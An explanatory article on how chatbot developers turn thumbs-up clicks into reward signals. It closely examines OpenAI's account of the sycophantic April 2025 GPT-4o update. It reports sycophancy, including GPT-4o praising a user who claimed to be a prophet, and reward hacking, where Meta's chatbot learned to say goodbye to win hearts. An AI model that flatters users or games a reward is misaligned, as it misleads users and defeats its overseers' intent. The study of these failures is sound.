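# Public disclosure of user-feedback reward signals in chatbot post-training

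## How a thumbs-up becomes part of a chatbot's training

A reward signal is a score used in training to make some of a chatbot's answers more likely and others less likely. A user-feedback signal is a reward signal that a developer derives from what people do in a chatbot product, such as clicking a thumbs-up. Commercial chatbots learn from several reward signals at once, and developers seldom publish which ones they use or how much each counts. OpenAI made a partial exception in its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where it disclosed that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

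### From text predictor to chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. The resulting model can reproduce many facts, but it continues text instead of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pre-trained, gave George W. Bush's name, then produced text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, gave Bush's name and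 his dates in office, then stopped.

Post-training accounts for the difference. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model keeps predicting the next word, but on example conversations where a good answer follows each question. People write some of these answers and existing models write others. InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

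In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt instead of copying an example. The reward signals rate these answers, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Because it rates whole answers rather than correcting the model word by word, as fine-tuning does, reinforcement learning works well for qualities that are hard to write down, such as tone. Developers now repeat these stages many times, in varying order.

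Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores. The chatbot writes several answers to each prompt (10 to 30 is common, according to Lambert), a scoring model ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the best ones.

Without a constraint, reinforcement learning will change a model a great deal for a small gain in reward, and the model may end up repeating itself or producing nonsense. Developers usually limit this with a KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For each new answer, the training program compares how probable the answer is under the current model and under the frozen copy, and subtracts from the reward in proportion to the difference. A high-scoring answer therefore loses part of its reward if the frozen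 copy would rarely have written it. A single setting controls the size of the deduction. The penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction, so it may penalise a modest drift towards flattery no more than a modest drift towards accuracy.

### Reward models and their two losses

Training produces far too many answers for people to rate each one, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of words. Developers train it to minimise a loss, a number that gets larger as the predictions get worse. How the loss is calculated depends on the kind of judgements collected.

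Paid annotators usually see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. For such pairs the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the answer the annotator chose and $y_r$ is the one the annotator rejected. The reward model gives an answer $y$ the score $r(x, y)$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is about 2.718, converts the difference between the two scores into an estimated probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the estimated probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding five points to every score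 changes neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

A thumbs-up arrives without a partner. The user saw one answer and reacted to it, or didn't. For this kind of data developers can use the binary cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{click}} = -\big[\,c \log p(x, y) + (1 - c)\log\big(1 - p(x, y)\big)\big]$$

The label $c$ is 1 if the user clicked thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, $x$ is now the conversation up to the answer $y$, and $p(x, y)$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance of a thumbs-up. One of the two terms is always zero. If the estimate is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the user clicks thumbs-up and 1.61 when they don't.

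When an annotator prefers one of two answers to the same question, the cause must lie in the answers, while a click may depend as much on the user's mood, the topic or something the chatbot wrote five turns earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without paired answers. They took a public set of annotators' comparisons, removed one answer from each pair at random and trained a reward model on the rest with the click loss. It was only 3% less accurate than the standard recipe at picking the answer annotators preferred, and the gap shrank with more data. The labels still came from annotators, however, so the experiment did not measure how noisy real clicks are.

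### One click, step by step

When a user clicks thumbs-up on an answer, the product records the click along with the conversation around it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on that entire conversation, even when the user has opted out of training. Under similar terms in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers the company's commercial products, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID and may train models on it. Both documents permit training without confirming that it happens. Some developers use clicks only to compare models, as Lambert points out, and users can't tell from the button how their clicks will be used.

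Next, the developer turns the click into a label. The Meta paper gives an unusually full public account of this step and those after it. Meta used the heart, or "Love", reaction that users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave on a message, labelling answers with a heart 1 and all others 0. Only about 0.1% of messages had hearts, so the team over-represented those messages until they made up 10% of a training set of one million examples. Each example held up to ten earlier turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer and the label. The team trained a small version of Llama 3 on these examples, using the click loss, to estimate the probability of a heart. When given one answer with a heart and one without, both from conversations outside the training set, the resulting reward model scores the answer with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

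Meta's rule for assigning zeros treats a satisfied reader who never taps anything the same as an annoyed one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem with copying. Many satisfied users don't copy an answer, so not copying is weak evidence that the answer failed. For *UXBench* (2026), Hong, Zeng and colleagues, most of them from the company Tencent, instead trained a reward model only on answers that users had explicitly rated. They used logs from a large Chinese assistant, with about 8,500 answers rated good and as many rated bad. The model correctly predicted the user's rating in 77% of test cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

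In the last step, the reward model scores answers that no user has seen. Meta's chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward models scored them, and the training program used the selected answer to update the chatbot, a form of rejection sampling. Separate scores for helpfulness and safety both influenced the same chatbot. At this stage, the original click affects training only through its slight influence on the reward model's parameters. That influence favors any future answer that resembles the one the user liked, in whatever respect the reward model has picked up.

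Before a general release, developers often run an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a model and compares how the groups behave. Han and colleagues compared a version trained without the heart signal against two trained with it, on at least a million prompts each. The version trained most heavily on the signal collected 28% more hearts, a rise from about 1,000 per million messages to about 1,280. OpenAI also counts thumbs in its A/B tests, so thumbs can be used both to train a model and to evaluate it afterwards.

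### Annotators, users and the people who never click

Developers can give annotators written instructions to put accuracy above charm, check their work and publish the instructions, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But annotators are expensive; Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 as a small one. Users give feedback for free and without instructions. The Meta team sees the lack of instructions as an advantage, because annotators' priorities may differ from those of the people who use the product. It is also a drawback, because nobody at the company has decided what a heart stands for. The team found that its reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes marked down appropriate refusals. Annotators, like users, can favour answers that agree with them, and a reward model will learn this from either group just as readily.

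A click is explicit feedback because the user means to express an opinion. Developers can also infer opinions from behaviour, such as copying an answer, rewording a question, continuing the chat or coming back the next day. Such evidence is far more common than clicks. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues counted 65 clicks on the dislike button, compared with 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google, where users had rated 0.6% of turns with a thumb. Software that classified the mood of users' next messages found a positive or negative signal in about 8%.

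User behaviour is harder to interpret than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Someone who shares an answer may admire it or be mocking it. Someone who continues a chat may be satisfied, or may keep typing because the assistant keeps failing them. In the Google data, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with about six for those with a positive tone, so a developer that rewarded longer conversations would have rewarded some of the worst ones.

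Clicks are rare mainly because clicking interrupts the user's work and doesn't improve the answer already on the screen. The people who do click are therefore an unrepresentative sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) uses the statistical term "missing not at random", meaning that whether a rating exists depends on the quality it should measure. The paper cites one deployed system where people mostly gave feedback when something broke. Raw feedback put the system's quality at 34%, while a corrected estimate came to 83%. Meta's hearts are biased the other way, clustering in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, often when users are saying goodbye. Because the bias depends on the button and on what people use the product for, there is no general correction that an outsider could apply. *Constraining Participation* (2024),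 which draws on a survey of ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback, argues that the design of the buttons also amplifies some perspectives and marginalises others.

### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, by flattery, agreement or validation, at the expense of truth or their interests. In April 2025 a user told GPT-4o that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the idea. Thumbs-up clicks could feed such behaviour because people rate an answer as they read it, usually before they can find out whether it was right. Nam and colleagues note that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

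Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Meta's experiment produced an example. Users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Training on hearts then taught the chatbot to say goodbye more often. In the most strongly trained version, which received 28% more hearts, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In one conversation, that version said goodbye repeatedly while the user typed gibberish. Sycophancy can also be a form of reward hacking, when users give flattery the thumbs-up that a developer had hoped would mark a useful answer.

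Han and colleagues could link the chatbot's goodbyes to users' heart reactions because they had the training data, the reward model and a comparison version trained without those reactions. A researcher, regulator or journalist normally has only the feedback buttons, the privacy page and the chatbot's answers. Lambert observes that the makers of the leading chatbots have not released full details of their training. What they do release tends to be a few sentences. How much of such a description can someone outside the company check?

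## Reading OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the flattering GPT-4o update in two blog posts, one on April 29, 2025 and a longer one on May 2. Most of the longer post covers how the company tests models before release and how it plans to improve that testing. Only two paragraphs discuss what went wrong in training. Outsiders who want to know how thumbs-up and thumbs-down data affected the model have to start with those paragraphs, where the exact wording matters.

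### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", and BGR, a technology news site, complained that he had not explained how. OpenAI gave only a little more detail in the April 25 entry of its *Model Release Notes*. The company wrote that it had adjusted when GPT-4o saves memories, improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics, and made it more "proactive" in guiding conversations, but did not mention thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

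Over the weekend, users posted many examples of GPT-4o's extravagant praise on social media. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted one in which it called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. He also reposted a message in which Altman conceded that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI had been monitoring usage and feedback since the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before every conversation, which can be done quickly because it requires no training. On Monday, April 28, the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

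The system prompt was also the first public explanation. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had now found a fix. A well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, had extracted the prompts from before and after the fix, and Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "sycophantic flattery". For a few days the prompts were the only evidence outsiders could get, and Willison at first wrote that the old one had caused the sycophancy. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" phrase as the cause, that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer, and that the new prompt was a stopgap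 while the company restored the old model.

### What OpenAI claimed, and how firmly

In its April 29 post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI named a single cause without hedging. It had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said this made the model's answers too supportive and insincere. OpenAI did not define short-term feedback, which could mean the thumbs data used in training, the results of A/B tests, or both.

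Three days later, OpenAI gave a more complicated and less firm explanation. It builds each update by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them in one model. This update combined attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, "among others". OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but "may have" contributed to the model's sycophancy when combined with the others. This wording left open the possibility that OpenAI would revise its explanation, or that some of the changes had contributed nothing.

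The claim is plausible because testing each change separately cannot reveal a problem that only the combination produces. Checking it would require an ablation, in which the developer retrains the model without one of the changes and measures the difference. Three changes allow eight combinations, including the one with no changes, and OpenAI indicated that it had made more than three changes. It did not say whether it had retrained the model with any of these combinations or had inferred the cause from the result.

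OpenAI stated outright that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but it was much more careful about the signal's effect. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", it wrote, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". This wording implies that the signal enlarged a shift that something else had started. Altman's remark about the last couple of updates also suggests this. The previous update was released on March 27, and if GPT-4o had already become more sycophantic then, a signal introduced in April cannot be the whole cause.

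OpenAI also defended the signal by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but this defence doesn't cover thumbs-up. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) found it easy to see why someone would click thumbs-down, but had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He was not surprised that those clicks might reward behaviour that hooks users without helping them. He also quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users who give thumbs ratings are always judging answers to their own prompts.

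Later research supports OpenAI's word "sometimes". In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human judgements and graded how far each answer validated the user's claim. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, the preferred answer was the more validating one 28% of the time and the less validating one 20% of the time. The rest were ties. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap grew from about 9 percentage points to 23. In Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the overall gap was 1.5 points, and on those invalid claims people slightly preferred the less validating answer. Human feedback can therefore reward unwarranted agreement, but how much depends on who gives it and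 on the topic. These results come from choices between two answers, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could favour or disfavour validation more strongly.

The central causal claim concerns a signal that OpenAI never identified. The company wrote that "we believe" the changes, taken together, had reduced the influence of its "primary reward signal", which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI hedged only the claim that the signal's influence had weakened. It stated as fact that the signal had previously restrained sycophancy, although it admitted in the same post that it had no pre-release tests that specifically tracked sycophancy. It may have learned of this effect from its research teams or from an analysis after the rollback, but it cited neither.

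It is also unclear how the primary reward signal was weakened. Adding a reward signal usually reduces the existing signals' share of the total, but memory and fresher data are not reward signals, and OpenAI did not explain how they could weaken one. It also did not say whether it had lowered the primary signal's weight (the number a signal is multiplied by when several are combined) or had kept the weight the same and added something alongside the signal.

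*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives reward signals a smaller role in sycophancy than OpenAI's account does. The study covered three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Three sycophancy tests on each model gave nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the larger rises came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' stated opinions went from 82% to 94% during a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

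These results do not refute OpenAI's claim, which is about the difference between two versions of GPT-4o. Most of a model's sycophancy can come from fine-tuning, and the model can still become more sycophantic when the developer adds a reward. But the results make the "fresher data" harder to ignore. OpenAI did not say at which stage of training it used that data, and if the data included new example conversations with a warmer tone, the reward signals may have mattered less than the May 2 post implies. Yang and colleagues also observe that blaming preferences tends to shift attention to users and away from the developer's own choice of training data. OpenAI did accept responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

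OpenAI committed itself least on memory as a cause. It had seen cases in which user memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a person between conversations, made the effects of sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory "broadly increases" sycophancy. The company did not say how hard it had looked for a general effect, so the lack of evidence may only mean that it had not looked closely.

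Outsiders can study the effect of memory more easily, because it acts while the chatbot is answering and a researcher can add or remove it. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models responded with and without that context. Profiles summarising what a model remembered about the user were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different person, while a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. Both results suggest a broader effect than OpenAI had seen, but they don't show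 how much memory contributed in April 2025, because OpenAI withdrew that version of GPT-4o within days.

### What the account leaves out

In the May 2 post OpenAI itself wrote that the set of reward signals, "and their relative weighting", shapes how a model behaves after training. By that standard the account lacks most of what a reader would need to judge it:

- OpenAI did not give the number of reward signals or their names. It listed some of the things it considers when choosing them: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The list ends with "and so on", and OpenAI did not say whether each item has a signal of its own.
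- It did not say what the primary reward signal measures. The signal could be a reward model trained on annotators' choices, a score for following the Model Spec, or a mixture. Without knowing which, nobody outside can work out why it would have restrained flattery.
- It gave no weight for any signal, before or after the update.
- It did not describe how clicks became scores. Readers do not know whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down counted equally, how OpenAI treated the great majority of answers that nobody rated, or whether it corrected for the unrepresentative group of people who click.
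- It reported no ablation that would separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of memory, fresher data and the unnamed changes.
- It published no measurement of the sycophancy. The model was "noticeably more sycophantic", but by how much, and on what test, is unknown.
- It did not say whether it had dropped the thumbs signal. The six process changes it announced on May 2 concern approval, testing and communication, and none concerns rewards.

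In its April 29 post, OpenAI wrote that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That sounds like a plan to replace one user-feedback signal with another. The company did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction, and one obvious measure, whether people keep coming back, would reward engagement.

### Was the thumbs signal new?

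OpenAI's two posts give different impressions of when it began training on thumbs data. On April 29 it presented this data as a routine part of training, writing that it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". This suggests that OpenAI had been training on thumbs data for some time. On May 2, however, it wrote that the update had introduced a thumbs signal as an additional reward, which suggests that it had just begun.

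Both statements could be true. OpenAI might already have used thumbs ratings in training without turning them into a reward, for example by picking well-rated conversations for supervised fine-tuning or sending badly rated ones to annotators. Or the ratings might already have fed into a reward model along with other data, and in April the company might have given them a separate reward model. OpenAI may also have worded the April post loosely, since the post came out as the rollback was finishing.

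Older documents suggest that OpenAI had used user feedback in some way before the April update. In its release note of August 12, 2024, OpenAI said that it was constantly "experimenting with new research methods based on user feedback". Its help page on data use permits training on any conversation that a user has rated, but does not specify a method. The May 2 post also described the change as an attempt to "better incorporate" user feedback, which suggests that OpenAI had already incorporated some. None of this shows that clicks had served as a reward before April. Willison (2025) took the May post to mean that they apparently had not, and was surprised because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, read the post the same way.

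The diagnosis depends on whether April was the first time OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If it was, the new signal is an obvious possible cause, and removing it is an obvious remedy. If OpenAI had rewarded the ratings for years without similar trouble, the cause must be something that changed, such as how much the signal counted, how OpenAI calculated it, or which other signals OpenAI combined it with. The reading that fits most of the evidence is that the ratings had shaped training indirectly before becoming a separate reward signal in April. OpenAI could briefly confirm or correct this.

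### How readers filled the gaps

OpenAI did not disclose the weights of its reward signals, but some readers have made claims about them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which four former chief technologists of US government agencies wrote for policymakers and enforcers, states that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics". OpenAI never wrote this, and the passages that the brief quotes in support mention only a new signal and a weakened primary one. A new signal can have a small weight. OpenAI's two posts mention weighting user satisfaction heavily only in the April 29 passage about the planned fix. The brief correctly points out that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent verification, but its list of open questions, which covers internal reports, approval procedures and safety benchmarks, includes none about reward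 weights.

Other retellings left out causes. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a paper on how sycophantic chatbots mislead beginners, attributes the episode to the thumbs signal alone and reports OpenAI as saying that "this change" weakened the primary signal. OpenAI had written "these changes", meaning the whole bundle, and did not blame the thumbs data alone. Hours after the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, took questions on Reddit, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. According to Georgetown Law, she said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback, which is consistent with almost any weight on the feedback and almost any account of how it affected the model.

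Lambert also filled a gap, but marked his additions as guesses. He thought OpenAI trains on user feedback "likely indirectly", and inferred that the company had built a separate reward model to predict thumbs ratings from single rated answers. There is good reason to believe him, because OpenAI's May 2 post described the thumbs signal as part of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores answers that no user has seen, so something has to predict how users would rate them, as with Meta's hearts.

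Lambert's next inference is less well supported. He suggested that this reward model had proved too easy to exploit, reasoning that reinforcement learning always optimizes the simplest of several rewards. But if the thumbs reward had very little weight, the model would have gained little by optimizing it. Lambert also took OpenAI's sentence on memory to mean that memory changes nothing for most users, but OpenAI said only that it lacked evidence of a broad effect.

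### How the posts were received

OpenAI disclosed more about the decision to launch than about the training. Its standard tests and A/B tests looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the update because users had reacted well to it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The A/B result was weak reassurance because it was based on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn.

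Willison had called the April 29 post "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the follow-up post, which reminded him of a good engineering postmortem of a service outage. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the judgment of people who had tried the model. Lambert expected the industry to cite the follow-up post as one of the best summaries of how a leading developer decides on a release. He credited OpenAI for publishing a Model Spec that others could use to judge the failure, but also thought the company had taken a risk by training on user data "without sufficient controls".

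Many well-respected people Lambert knew believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only when users objected. Lambert disagreed. He had spoken to leading people who train chatbots' behaviour at several companies, and he said they were not thinking about user retention at all. Those conversations were private, and neither post gives readers a way to check his account of them.

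Lowe, who had recently been criticising the company, was glad that it had shared more, but he objected to using thumbs-up data at all. He wrote that doing so is risky because "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong". Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, went further and argued that no reward should come from users, since a model that learns from such a reward will learn to manipulate them. The closest OpenAI came to answering this objection was its remark that the signal is often useful.

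Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, welcomed the company's plain admission that its release process included no sycophancy tests. He had already pointed out, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025), that the Model Spec has an entire section telling the model not to be sycophantic. OpenAI had released a model without checking whether it met the company's own written goal. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler then asked what such tests would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem. He had also warned Goldman that training against sycophancy may only teach a model to avoid it where it would be obvious. If so, a developer could publish an improved test score without having fixed much.

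### The claims and what would test them

The table separates OpenAI's claims because some are far better supported than others. Outsiders can run only the memory test, and only on models that are still available. The other tests require records or models that OpenAI holds.

| OpenAI's claim | How firmly stated | Public support | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much focus on short-term feedback skewed the model (April 29) | Flatly | The May 2 post mentions a thumbs signal, as one change among several | A definition of short-term feedback, and its share of the reward before and after the update |
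| Several changes, each beneficial alone, tipped the model together | "Early assessment", "may have" | OpenAI's description of testing changes separately and then combining them | Retraining with each change left out in turn |
| The update introduced an additional reward signal from thumbs | Flatly | OpenAI's word; the April 29 post suggests some earlier use of thumbs | The list of reward signals for this update and for the March 27 version |
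| User feedback amplified the shift | "Can sometimes", "likely" | Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weak and uneven preference for validating answers in other data | Scoring matched flattering and plain answers with the thumbs reward, and retraining without it |
| The changes weakened the primary reward signal | "We believe" | None published | Each signal's weight and the spread of its scores, before and after |
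| The primary signal had been holding sycophancy in check | Flatly | None published; OpenAI had no release tests for sycophancy | The primary signal's scores for matched flattering and plain answers |
| Memory worsens sycophancy in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect | An observation with a disclaimer | Jain and Park and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found increases in other settings | The same questions with memory switched on and off |

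## Comparing the account with later statements, reporting and court records

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's models and internal records can still compare the company's account with journalists' interviews with employees, OpenAI's own later documents, and lawsuits. These sources are useful only if they contain information that did not come from OpenAI's two posts. Much of the later writing about the April update repeats those posts, so its agreement with them does not confirm OpenAI's account.

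### What employees told The New York Times

New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

According to the article, OpenAI engineers made many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. The company kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three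 employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company and began tracking how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who was head of ChatGPT by 2025, told the reporters that this was controversial because the priority until then had been whether a research demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

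All of this concerns which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote only one sentence about training, reporting that after HH failed, teams at OpenAI examined what had gone into it and found that "they had weighted too heavily the ChatGPT exchanges that users liked". This is closer to a statement about weights than anything in OpenAI's posts, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have multiplied a thumbs reward by too large a number, or liked conversations may have made up too much of the data for fine-tuning or for training a reward model. The reporters gave no figure and did not attribute the finding to particular sources, although they said how many sources they had for the A/B result and the Slack channel.

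### Where the reporting and the May post differ

The two accounts largely agree about the launch, but the reporting identifies daily return as one of the measures on which the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI had said that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns" as well as thumbs and side-by-side preferences, but it hadn't named any patterns. If daily return was one of them, HH's success rested on more than the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI had trained it to earn. That isn't much more reassuring, because flattery can also bring people back.

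Nobody in the article claims that OpenAI rewarded the model for return visits during training. But a company that trains many versions and releases the one people return to most is still selecting for return visits, only more weakly than reinforcement learning would. Even a complete list of reward signals would not reveal this. An outsider would also need to know how many versions OpenAI compared and which measures it used.

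The accounts conflict over whether anyone had identified the problem before the launch. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A Slack channel about sycophancy is hard to reconcile with that statement. The team may have discussed the problem informally without recording it as a test result, or it may have opened the channel after the release, although the order of events in the article suggests the channel came first. The channel's creation date and first messages would probably show which explanation is correct.

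They also differ on the cause. On May 2 OpenAI suspected several changes acting together, while the Times article gives only one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the discovery as part of an emergency meeting that began on Monday, April 28, the day before OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback" in its first post. Although the article came out six months later, its explanation may therefore be what staff believed that week, before the company settled on a more complicated one, rather than the result of a finished analysis. The article is good evidence that people inside OpenAI suspected the weight on users' ratings, but weaker evidence that they had confirmed it by retraining the model. It also gives some support to Georgetown Law's claim about heavier weights on user satisfaction, for which OpenAI's posts had provided none.

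The reporting is most damaging about the rollback. OpenAI returned users to the version from late March, which staff called GG, and described it on May 2 as having "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also sycophantic, and OpenAI kept it because reverting to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG could still have been more balanced than HH, so OpenAI's description may be accurate, but it did not indicate that the problem had survived the rollback. Altman had also begun receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

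OpenAI's later documents are consistent with this account. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had at times failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said it had adjusted the system prompt of "the model that remained in production". The evidence about GG strengthens the earlier suspicion that a reward introduced in April was not the whole cause.

Retellings of the investigation have blurred the distinction between training a model and choosing which version to launch. The technology site The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* that OpenAI "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates". The Times reporters had described return rates as a way of judging versions that already existed. But their opening image of a company that "turns a dial" encourages the reading that OpenAI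 trained the chatbot to increase engagement, and they never identify the dial.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since May 2025

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) on August 4, three months after the rollback. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. Most of the post concerns the product, including new reminders to take a break, but one sentence relevant to training states that OpenAI had rolled back the update and "changed how we use feedback". This could mean that OpenAI dropped the thumbs signal, lowered its weight, calculated it differently, or relied on it less in A/B tests.

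OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document published alongside the model to describe its safety testing, came three days later and was more informative because it named a reward component, explained roughly what it measured and reported results. According to the card, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

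These figures are more than OpenAI published about the April update, but they don't show how sycophantic HH was, because the comparison is with the most recent GPT-4o. OpenAI did not explain in the same passage what a score of 0.145 means, who or what did the scoring, or whether the scorer used in training also produced the test results. If it did, the model may have partly learned that scorer's blind spots. The passage includes no reward weight and no mention of thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI had credited its primary reward signal with restraining sycophancy. For GPT-5 it trained against sycophancy directly, but readers can't tell whether the new score supplements the primary signal or forms part of it.

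The same card describes another use of user behaviour, in GPT-5's router, a program that decides which of several models should answer a message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on when users switch models, how often they prefer a response and whether answers are measurably correct. Users' reactions can therefore change which answers people get without changing the chatbot's parameters. If people prefer the more flattering of two models, such a router could learn to send their messages to that model, unless the correctness measure or something else prevents this. OpenAI did not state how much weight it gives each of the three signals.

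The system cards of 2026 are less forthcoming about rewards:

- In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, the company described using feedback as a test. It collected conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors and measured how the new model handled them. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but the share of responses with an error fell by only 3%, because the model made more claims per response.
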